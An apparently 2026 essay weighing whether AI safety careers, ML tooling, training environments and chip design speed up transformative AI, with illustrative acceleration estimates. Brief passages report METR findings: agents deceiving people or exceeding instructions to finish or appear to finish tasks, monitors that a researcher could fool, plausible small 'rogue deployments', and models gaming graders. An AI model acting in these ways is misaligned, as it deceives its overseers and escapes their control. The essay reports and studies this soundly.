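Evidence from inside the labs suggests that much of their safety work has a practical effect. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, although their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic could disable or fool its monitors with modest effort. So the teams that build these monitors stop some real misbehaviour, but having monitors doesn't prove that a company's AI is safe.

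A safety team helps if the company would have released the same model anyway, but a respondent to 80,000 Hours warned that it can also lead the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Carlsmith worries that by joining Anthropic he leads people to trust it more than they should, and he published an essay about his doubts partly to limit this. Most recruits never write such an essay, so people outside see only that another safety researcher has joined.

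### How human feedback turned into a product

The best-known case of safety research that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

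Earlier language models mainly continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce a list of further questions. RLHF made them much better at following instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, came out that November and set off a race among technology companies.

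Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in a 2023 essay. He thought RLHF had so far had little effect on companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that researchers need a basic way of training models on human judgement before they can work on the harder problem of supervising systems that people can't easily judge. In his view, holding RLHF back might have hidden how capable models had become, making progress more sudden once companies noticed.

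Christiano made the earlier guess that ChatGPT's effect on investment might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. His opponent was inclined to multiply that estimate by three to five.

Whether early RLHF work did net harm depends a lot on this disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that the work took 50 person-years and was responsible for all of ChatGPT's effect on the date. The last column uses the earlier exchange rate of eight hours for each year of safety work.

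| Total acceleration (illustrative) | Acceleration per person-year | Years of safety work cancelled per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.4 hours | 0.4 |
| 2 weeks | 6.7 hours | 0.8 |
| 10 weeks (2 weeks, multiplied by five) | 34 hours | 4.2 |

On Christiano's figures, each year of RLHF work sped up AI three to six times as much as a year of average capabilities research, which is assumed to speed it up by 70 minutes. A year of RLHF work still did net good if it was worth as much as an ordinary year of safety work. On his opponent's highest figure, it had to be worth more than four ordinary years. But if only a quarter of ChatGPT's effect depended on RLHF, because imitation would have produced a fairly good chatbot anyway, even that requirement falls to about one year.

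The benefit of RLHF is as uncertain as the harm. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, which may include answers that only look good. METR found that the AI agents it studied in 2026 routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Other kinds of training may have caused this, but a decade of work on human feedback has not prevented it.

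Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too cautious about safety work that speeds up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. The RLHF case suggests that researchers should worry most about methods that make a model much easier to sell, which typical safety projects don't produce.

### Hendrycks's test

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed that safety researchers choose projects that improve safety relative to general capabilities. Researchers can check whether a method does this by scoring a model on safety and on general capabilities before and after they apply it. A method easily passes if it makes a model harder to trick into helping criminals without making it better at mathematics or reading. Making a model larger fails the test if the model gives fewer false answers only because it knows more.

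The rule addresses a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2024. They compared many language models and found that scores on many safety tests correlate strongly with general ability. A lab could therefore train a more capable model and report the result as progress in safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

The rule handles RLHF badly, because benchmark scores don't measure how much people want a product. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. By that measure, RLHF added almost nothing to general ability and would pass the rule. Yet it turned a model that was awkward to use into one that many people would pay for, and the revenue paid for larger models.

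The test also misses ideas that other people use later. A study of what happens inside a model changes no scores when it appears, so the test shows no capabilities externality, but an engineer may read the study and design a better model. Hyena Hierarchy appears to have originated this way.

Some safety properties are also useful abilities. Customers prefer honest models, so work that reduces deception also makes a better product. One safety researcher struggled to think of any useful safety work that doesn't advance capabilities a little, and thought it would be silly if nobody worked on deception because of that. Researchers who avoided every such project might be left with work that no lab would use.

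Finally, the test compares scores, but a project's harm depends on how much sooner it makes transformative AI arrive. A safety project does net good if the value of its safety work, S, is greater than r × A, where A is the acceleration it causes and r is the harm per hour of acceleration. Suppose a project is worth two years of ordinary safety work and brings transformative AI forward by 12 hours. If eight hours of acceleration cancel one year of safety work, the project gains half a year overall. If four hours cancel one year, it loses a year, even though its test scores are the same. The test works well for catching projects that are presented as safety work but mainly improve general ability. Researchers still have to think separately about who will use the results and what the company will sell.

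### The same skills at an independent evaluator

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that somebody neutral should develop tests for dangerous AI. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective outside the company. Other lab researchers have since left for independent safety work. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was making this move at the same time as Benton, and METR now lists Engels as staff.

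METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and now lists at least 32 technical and operations staff. Money no longer limits it much. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for about 140 years of one researcher's work.

Finding the people is harder. In June METR was pleased with its recruitment and had hired from top PhD programmes. By September Barnes said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Demand for evaluators had grown quickly in between. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work within their companies, and governments wanted assessments too. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes METR's complaint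 that independent organisations and the labs' own safety teams are "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

Labs, by contrast, have had many more applicants for safety jobs than places. The next candidate may be nearly as good, so a new recruit at a lab probably adds less than one at an organisation with posts it can't fill. This can outweigh the advantage of working inside a lab. Suppose a lab's models and computing power make a safety researcher twice as productive, but one more willing applicant adds only 0.2 of a worker at a lab, compared with 0.8 at an evaluator. The applicant then adds the equivalent of 0.4 of an outside worker at the lab, half as much as at the evaluator, though the comparison also depends on how many of the displaced applicants continue in safety research outside the labs.

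| Displaced applicants who stay in safety research | Net gain from joining a lab | Net gain from joining an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 years of safety work | 0.8 years |
| Two-thirds | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| All | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |

Working at the lab is better if most rejected applicants find other safety jobs, but working at the evaluator is better if most leave the field or go into capabilities research. Applicants who narrowly miss a lab job could help ease the staff shortage at evaluators if they have the right skills and know the jobs exist.

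### How much outsiders can see

Evaluators used to have far less access to models than lab employees did, and METR once considered the labs' unwillingness to share information a bigger obstacle than its own shortage of staff. That gap has narrowed, and METR used the most capable internal models at all four companies covered by the Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

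Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

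Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who examines them, so a critical evaluator may worry about losing access. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Balesni feared that the company would use them to justify ending its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test, run with Redwood Research, that found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

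Evaluators can also help shield companies from criticism. A lab can advertise that METR has examined its models even if the examination was brief. METR has tried to correct the belief that it officially oversees every lab. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, so a researcher can't join a lab and give part of their salary to METR.

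Outside evaluators also depend on cooperative people inside the labs. METR and Redwood needed an OpenAI employee's help to find the right records for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak provided it. If every worried researcher left for an evaluator, the evaluators would have fewer people inside the labs to ask.

### Government institutes and research nonprofits

Government work suits people who want their findings to have legal force. An evaluator usually needs a company's consent, while a regulator can sometimes demand information. Researchers can also inform government decisions without becoming civil servants. The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute works with METR and helps fund it, and METR's president,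 Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. But only people inside government can decide what a regulator asks and what it does with the answers.

The order in which someone takes these jobs matters. Someone who spends a few years at a lab learns where companies keep their records and which safety claims deserve suspicion, which is useful for an evaluator or regulator. But having worked there can make governments doubt the person's independence, especially if they still own shares. Benton and Barnes went from a lab to an evaluator. Carlsmith went from a grantmaker to a lab after publishing his main views on AI risk, so he and others can check whether his views have drifted.

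Research nonprofits offer the most freedom to choose a problem. They suit theoretical work, new approaches that no lab has accepted yet, and research that might embarrass a company. They usually pay less than a lab and have less computing power, and their researchers must persuade others to use the results. A lab is still hard to replace for work that needs a frontier model every day. But researchers who want to check a lab's claims can now get much of the same access at METR, which has vacancies.

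## Building general machine-learning tools

Engineers who turn down capabilities research can still build the software and data that researchers use. The 2022 ranking put most of this work two levels below research at companies trying to build AGI, although these products contribute to frontier models in very different ways.

A framework such as PyTorch supplies ready-made parts for neural networks. A programmer describes the layers of a model, and the framework calculates how to adjust its parameters during training and sends the arithmetic to the chips. Academics, companies and hobbyists use PyTorch for free, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) draws on job adverts from leading labs and technology companies, which expect both researchers and engineers to know such frameworks. A better framework saves researchers time and can get more work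 out of each chip.

An experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases records the settings and results of every training run, so that a team can see which change helped and avoid repeating failed experiments. University groups and companies use Weights & Biases, and OpenAI was an early customer.

Companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize sell training data or simulated workplaces where models practise tasks. Their main customers are AI companies, which use these products directly to train their models.

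Some engineers build tools specifically for safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect as free software in 2024. A researcher gives it problems, a way for a model to attempt them and a way to score the results, and can then run the same test on many models. Government institutes and independent evaluators use it to look for dangerous abilities. Inspect could also speed up frontier training if developers use the same tests to find what their models can't yet do.

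### A small saving for many people

The usual argument for ranking tools below capabilities research is that most users don't work on frontier AI. A biologist who uses PyTorch to count cells gets the same benefit as a researcher at OpenAI. But a good tool helps every frontier researcher at once, and if it is free, price doesn't limit its spread.

Suppose 50 people build and maintain a tool that saves researchers 1% of their time. Each builder adds the equivalent of 0.02% of the field's labour, compared with 0.03% for one of 3,000 capabilities researchers. If 1% more labour speeds up progress by 0.4%, as assumed earlier, a year of the builder's work brings transformative AI forward by 42 minutes and a year of the researcher's by 70. The two would be equal if the tool saved 1.7% of researchers' time, or if 30 people worked on it instead of 50.

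Users outside the frontier labs don't make this acceleration any smaller. If the tool has a million users, 3,000 of them at frontier labs, it saves 10,000 years of work each year, 30 of them at the labs. It would still save those 30 years if nobody else used it. The other users do make the tool more useful to the world, because it saves more than 330 hours elsewhere for every hour it saves at a frontier lab.

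A tool's effect on the speed of AI research depends on how much time it saves compared with the next best tool. PyTorch saves far more than 1% compared with writing everything by hand, but without it researchers would have used Google's TensorFlow or JAX. Someone who joins a mature project with good competitors may therefore add much less than the illustration assumes.

Frameworks can also make training itself cheaper. On the earlier figures, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.83-fold, so the two together grow 11.6-fold. A change that makes all training 1% more efficient then saves

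8,766 hours × ln 1.01 / ln 11.6 = 36 hours

or 43 minutes for each of 50 builders, almost the same as the 1% saving in time. A 10% gain in efficiency would save two weeks, or nearly seven hours per builder. People who make training run faster can therefore matter more than average capabilities researchers, provided the labs would not have found the same improvement themselves.

### Whether frontier labs use the tool

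These figures assume that every frontier lab uses the tool, and the effect shrinks in proportion if some build their own.

| Who uses the tool (illustrative) | Frontier labour saved | Acceleration per builder per year |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier labs | 1% | 42 minutes |
| Labs with half of the researchers | 0.5% | 21 minutes |
| Labs with a tenth of the researchers | 0.1% | 4 minutes |
| No frontier lab | 0% | None directly |

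Labs use general tools and also build their own. DeepMind asks its research engineers to know JAX, which Google developed. Piskala describes research engineers who build in-house tools for handling data, evaluating models and monitoring large experiments. A lab can also buy a tool it depends on. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Neptune, an experiment tracker. Neptune then closed its service to other customers, so engineers who had been building a general tool ended up building one for a single frontier lab.

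AI agents make it easier for labs to build their own tools. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes how OpenAI's Codex set up two of NVIDIA's free training libraries and wrote a new exercise in which a model counts objects in pictures. Codex then trained a small model on the exercise, which raised the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. An agent that can do this could probably also write a simple experiment tracker. But Codex relied on NVIDIA's libraries, which rely on other free software, so good public tools now save agents' time as well as people's.

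If the leading labs have their own systems, free tools mainly help the companies trailing them. This may hardly change when the first transformative AI arrives, but it lets more companies train powerful models, which could make the race harder to restrain. Investors are putting a lot of money into such tools. In May 2026, RadixArk, which builds commercial products on two free AI tools, raised $100 million from backers including Nvidia and AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026). Someone considering a job at such a company can learn more about who their work would help from its list of largest customers than from its total number of users.

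### Training environments

Reinforcement learning now needs a large supply of tasks for models to practise on. Models attempt these tasks in training environments, which are simulated settings such as a copy of a company's code or a replica of a shopping website. Each task comes with instructions and a grader. For example, the instructions may be to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the code works. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored well.

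Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at companies that build or use these environments. These people worried most about models finding ways to get a high score without doing the task. Difficulty matters too, because a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. Several people wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

The customers here are companies training models, so the argument that most users are not at the frontier fails. An employee at one supplier told Barber and Denain that it received perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for testing. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. When Mercor, another supplier,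 bought an environment company in July 2026, its chief wrote that the main constraint on reinforcement learning had shifted to the environments, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He had a commercial interest in that claim, but Barber and Denain also call environments a key bottleneck.

Prices allow a rough estimate of one builder's effect. In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Suppose an engineer makes 50 of the most expensive kind in a year. They are worth $1 million, or 0.1% of a $1 billion supply. If environments account for 5% of AI progress, the engineer brings transformative AI forward by

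8,766 hours × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.44 hours

or 26 minutes, before any allowance for replacement. With tasks at $2,000 each, the figure is under three minutes.

The 5% is a guess based on cost, since $1 billion is about a twentieth of what OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. If environments are as much of a bottleneck as the suppliers think, their share may be much higher. If it were 20%, the engineer with the expensive tasks would bring the date forward by an hour and 45 minutes, more than the average capabilities researcher would.

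Suppliers can also sell the same environment to several labs. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much, so many buyers do without them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American suppliers sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs, which have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. An engineer who worries about races between companies may therefore be helping several competitors at once. Exclusive contracts only partly prevent that, because a supplier can apply what it learned from one lab's order to a similar environment for a competitor.

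Task writers are probably easy to replace. Mechanize's *Junior Software Engineer* advert was for people with up to two years' experience and required no background in machine learning. People who can manage quality are scarcer. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Mechanize estimates that labs spend around $2,400 of compute training on each task, so bad tasks are expensive. Someone who catches them may speed up training more than someone who writes dozens of new ones.

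Labs also build environments themselves. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. These are capabilities jobs, whatever their titles. Working for an outside supplier doesn't guarantee much distance from the labs. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025 and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new "Superintelligence" unit. TIME (2025) reports that Scale then expected its relationships with Meta's rivals to worsen.

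### Mechanize and its critics

In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and measures what models can do, to found Mechanize. The founders said in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that they would build environments, tests and training data for automating the whole economy. They pointed out that employers pay about $18 trillion a year in wages in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. They expected automation to raise living standards enormously and wanted this to happen as soon as possible. They also expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center".

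*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the launch drew a lot of ridicule and anger. Many ordinary readers disliked the idea of replacing all workers. People worried about AI risk complained instead that Epoch AI had received money from funders who wanted to make AI safer, and now some of its staff were leaving to speed AI up. In an online discussion, one critic wondered whether Mechanize would also benefit from tests developed at Epoch AI. Another participant asked whether an organisation whose views change should return unspent donations, although donors to Epoch AI had arguably received the research they paid for.

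Defenders replied that the founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk and were acting on what they believed. A critic answered that their sincerity didn't make the work less harmful. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, wrote that he had helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He added that his staff held a range of views. It is hard to infer employees' aims from what their organisation studies, because good forecasts and measurements of AI are useful both to people who want to slow it down and to people who want to build it faster.

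One of Mechanize's investors said he was far more worried about "geniuses in a data center" than about AI that does ordinary economic work. This would be a good defence if developers could automate ordinary jobs without automating AI research. But Mechanize began with software engineering, and AI research consists largely of writing, testing and running software. Another participant pointed out that better training environments would help automate both kinds of work. The critics have the stronger argument here, especially now that agents complete many of OpenAI's shorter research tasks unaided.

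By 2026 the company had about 35 staff. Each task took one engineer about a week, and most of the effort went into making the grader fair and hard to cheat. In August, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, Google was in talks to hire some of the staff and license the technology for more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. Part of that sum would pay for licences and perhaps compensate investors, and catching up with rivals in coding, as Google wanted to do, adds less to overall progress than a new discovery. Even so, the sum suggests that the best environment builders are much harder to replace than the advert for junior engineers implies.

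### When safety tests guide developers

A test and a training environment have nearly the same parts: a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the result. A test built to find out whether AI has become dangerous may therefore also help developers improve AI. Barber and Denain describe environments based on well-known tests, and one researcher told them that people who create widely used tests are probably the best at creating environments.

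Commercial suppliers already sell products for both capabilities and safety work. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* offers training environments and a hacking test that safety teams can use to measure a model before release. In May 2026, Mechanize published a test that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Evaluators could use such a test to judge how long an AI can work without help, and developers could use it to decide what to train next.

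Training directly on a safety test probably does little harm. Suppose a test has 300 tasks that would cost $2,000 each to buy, for a total of $600,000, or 0.06% of a $1 billion supply. Assuming the same 5% share of progress as before, training on all of them would bring transformative AI forward by about 16 minutes. At the usual conversion rate, this cancels the benefit of roughly 12 days of one safety worker's time, and a useful test should easily do more good than that.

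Tests can have a larger effect by giving developers ideas. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described how ARC Evals, as METR was then called, had tested whether the model could act on its own. One safety researcher worried that this had inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a model break a goal into steps and carry them out. The researcher thought it had probably made no more than a few weeks' difference, because other developers were already working on similar programs. The researcher also thought the tests had done much more good than harm.

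If transformative AI arrived three weeks earlier, that would cancel about 63 years of one person's safety work. More plausibly, only programs like AutoGPT arrived three weeks earlier. If such programs account for 1% of AI progress, transformative AI would arrive about five hours earlier, which would cancel about seven and a half months of one person's safety work. On this estimate, METR's tests did more good than harm if they were worth more than those seven and a half months.

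How much a test helps AI developers commercially also depends on what it measures. A developer learns little about what customers will buy from a test of whether a model sabotages its overseers. But a test of whether the model can complete a week of software work measures both danger and commercial value, and a good public score can attract investors. Evaluators can reduce the commercial benefit by keeping tasks private or publishing only what people need to judge the danger. Tools such as Inspect are harder to restrict because anyone can use them for any test, but a frontier lab probably already has its own testing software.

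### Applications, infrastructure and arXiv

In 2023 an engineer struggling to find a safety job asked which jobs the warning against capabilities research covered. The engineer was considering user-interface work at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a less advanced AI company, and a job at a firm that used OpenAI's models without training its own. One reply advised working on applications of existing AI and avoiding user-interface or infrastructure work for any company advancing the frontier of AI.

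A rough calculation supports the advice about applications. By the earlier guess, $10 billion of extra investment in AI might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. An engineer whose product earns a lab $1 million a year would bring it forward by one or two minutes, even if the lab reinvested every dollar. The guess dates from 2023, and $1 million is a smaller share of AI spending now. An application can do more harm if it attracts many new investors, as ChatGPT did.

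Infrastructure work at a frontier lab is closer to capabilities research. Piskala quotes Anthropic as saying that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". The people who keep a large training run going, or make it use fewer chips, contribute directly to the next model. User-interface work speeds up AI less directly, mostly by bringing in money.

A participant in the 2022 thread asked about working to improve arXiv, a paper archive that serves many fields besides AI. Some people had warned the participant that making arXiv too good might "accidentally fix ML research". Small improvements to something everyone uses can add up. If one engineer saved every frontier researcher a minute in each eight-hour day, transformative AI would arrive about seven hours earlier for each year the saving lasted, which is six times the effect of an average capabilities researcher.

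Safety researchers would also save a minute a day, which adds up to 1.25 years of work each year across the field's 600 technical workers. Seven hours of acceleration cancel about 0.9 years of work, so the improvement does slightly more good than harm, even without counting its benefits to medicine or physics. The same comparison applies to PyTorch or any other tool that saves both groups an equal share of their time. Saving everyone ten minutes instead of one multiplies both the good and the harm by ten.

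The harm could easily exceed the benefit. It would do so, rising to about 1.8 years, if the field's time just before transformative AI is worth twice as much as its time now. An engineer at arXiv can reduce the harm relative to the benefit by choosing features that help safety researchers more than frontier labs, such as better ways to find work on AI's dangers.

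## Designing AI chips

Every frontier model runs on chips that a few companies design, so a good chip can speed up AI research as widely as a good software tool. The 2022 ranking gave the two kinds of work the same rank. But chip designers far outnumber the builders of any one tool, and their designs take years to reach a data centre.

Training or running a model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does an enormous number of them at once. Designers decide how to arrange its circuits, how many digits its arithmetic uses and how fast it moves numbers in and out of memory. These choices, together with smaller transistors, have made computation much cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

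Leading chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so a data centre with a fixed electricity supply can do more work when its owner installs new ones. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found breakdowns. Cheaper computation therefore frees a lot of money, which labs spend on larger training runs and more experiments.

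### Better chips, more chips and more money

Suppose the computation that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, while the computation used to train frontier models grows 4.5-fold. Better chips then account for

ln 1.35 / ln 4.5 = 20%

of the growth, and higher spending for the other 80%.

On current figures, better chips account for a slightly larger share of the growth in training computation, 25%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and performance per dollar 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which gives a share of ln 1.49 / ln 5. The 90% interval for the yearly gain in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%, which puts the share between 19% and 31%. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for most of the rest.

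That money buys more chips and more time on them. Epoch AI found that in training runs since 2018, the performance of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year (about 27% of the growth in training compute), the number of chips 1.69-fold (about 40%) and the length of the run 1.53-fold (about 33%). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth mainly to larger supercomputers, the biggest of which have more than 100,000 chips. Spending is still rising. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to invest 75% more in 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

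Labs can't lengthen training runs forever. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027. Chip supply is also a constraint. The total computing power of new AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, so training computation can keep growing fivefold a year only if training runs use an ever larger share of that power. If growth in training computation slowed to 2.5-fold a year while chips kept improving at the same rate, better chips would account for 44% of that growth.

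### One designer among thousands

Computing power is only part of AI progress. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become 2.83 times as efficient, better chips account for

ln 1.49 / (ln 5 + ln 2.83) = 15%

of all progress. A year of improvement in chips therefore brings transformative AI forward by about 1,315 hours, or 55 days.

Thousands of engineers share the credit for better AI chips. Nvidia alone had about 31,000 people in research and development at the start of 2026, though many of them work on software or on products for games and cars. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. If the equivalent of 30,000 engineers work on improving AI chips, a year of one engineer's work brings transformative AI forward by 2.6 minutes. If the number is 10,000, it's eight minutes. Both estimates are illustrative and probably too high, because part of the gain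 comes from manufacturers making transistors smaller.

The average capabilities researcher, at 70 minutes, has the same effect as 27 of these designers. This ratio can be compared with a guess from the 2022 thread, where one participant thought it less risky for 40 people to join Next Silicon than for one person to go into capabilities research. Next Silicon makes supercomputer chips, and the participant knew little about them except that the company had not optimised them for neural networks.

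Forty average AI chip designers would bring transformative AI forward by about an hour and three-quarters, more than one average researcher would. But if frontier AI made up only a tenth of the work done on Next Silicon's chips, the 40 recruits would bring it forward by about ten minutes. The guess that they would speed up AI less than one researcher would then be right by a wide margin. It would also be right for 40 AI chip designers if the researcher were one of the exceptional few, who each have more effect than 1,300 designers. The participant thought it would be even safer if nobody took either job.

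### The case for custom chips

Some people expect small teams to achieve much more than this average by designing chips for a particular kind of model. In 2021, after Google used machine learning to arrange the parts of its next AI chip, an engineer who had worked on chip layout doubted that a better arrangement would make a chip even 1% faster, because processors already do other work while they wait for data. The engineer thought the main benefit of using machine learning would be saving designers' time.

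Another participant was more excited about what designers might do with that time. Graphics chips had been five to ten times as good as ordinary processors for deep learning, and Google's own AI chips were 15 to 30 times as good as the hardware it used before. Producing a chip suited to a new kind of model normally takes years. The participant thought that if designers could do it in days, they might speed up new kinds of work by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

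A critic replied that the earlier jumps came from devoting more of each chip's transistors to useful arithmetic. That share can't exceed 100%, so the critic expected less than another tenfold gain from this source. The optimist mostly agreed about existing kinds of model, where Google's chips were already within about a factor of four of the practical limit.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, suggests that custom designs can produce gains far above 1%, though well short of tenfold. Avcıoğlu (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems* that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as two leading Nvidia systems in OpenAI's tests. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that they visited OpenAI's labs and found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several open models. However, OpenAI didn't compare it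 with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which a lab would otherwise be buying.

Jalapeño is designed to run finished models, not train them. It can still speed up research, because reinforcement learning requires models to make many attempts at each task, and AI agents now do part of the labs' work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Raw speed doesn't measure this gain, which depends on memory and on the links between chips.

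TBPN Digest (2025), a news summary, put OpenAI's chip team at about 40 engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that their chip uses a fifth of OpenAI's electricity, that electricity limits the company's computing power, and that the chip does 1.7 times as much work per watt as the alternative. OpenAI then has 14% more computing power. At current rates of progress this saves one lab

8,766 hours × ln 1.14 / (ln 5 + ln 2.83) = 434 hours

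or about 145 hours for the field if OpenAI makes a third of frontier progress. The table divides the saving among the people who worked on the chip for two years. It includes a larger team because engineers at the chip company Broadcom helped turn the design into a working product.

| Gain in work per watt (illustrative) | People who share the credit | Acceleration per person per year |
|---|---|---|
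| 70% | 40 | 1.8 hours |
| 70% | 200 | 22 minutes |
| 10% | 40 | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 200 | 3 minutes |

A designer on a small, very successful team could speed up AI more than the average capabilities researcher. But if many people share the credit and Nvidia's next chip is nearly as good as the team's, that designer speeds up AI about as much as an ordinary chip designer does.

### What limits the supply of chips

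A better chip design adds to the world's computing power only if it gets more out of whatever is scarce. In 2024 and 2025 that was usually electricity for data centres. By May 2026 it was chip production, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Most AI chip designers depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Since late 2025, TSMC has run its most heavily used advanced production lines at or above planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

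Memory is also scarce. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory manufacturers were losing money in 2023 and 2024, so they cut investment in new factories just before demand soared. Packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, was the tightest constraint in 2023 and has eased since. But a packaging shortage reportedly still led analysts to lower their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

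The order of these constraints changes quickly. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. They could then get more processors by outbidding smartphone makers, but by spring 2026 they were nearing the limit of what they could get this way.

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency said the main supply chain shortages were in packaging, memory and power equipment, and expected them to last for years. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency also blamed delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply. Transmission lines can take three to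 five times longer to build than power plants or data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

A lack of good designs does not limit how many chips factories make, but while factories are full, better design is one of the few quick ways to get more computing power from them. A chip that does 10% more work with the same silicon and memory adds 10% to the computing power from every wafer it uses. A new chip that does no better than Nvidia's adds nothing, because it uses wafers that Nvidia would have used. If grid connections become the tightest constraint again, work per watt will matter most.

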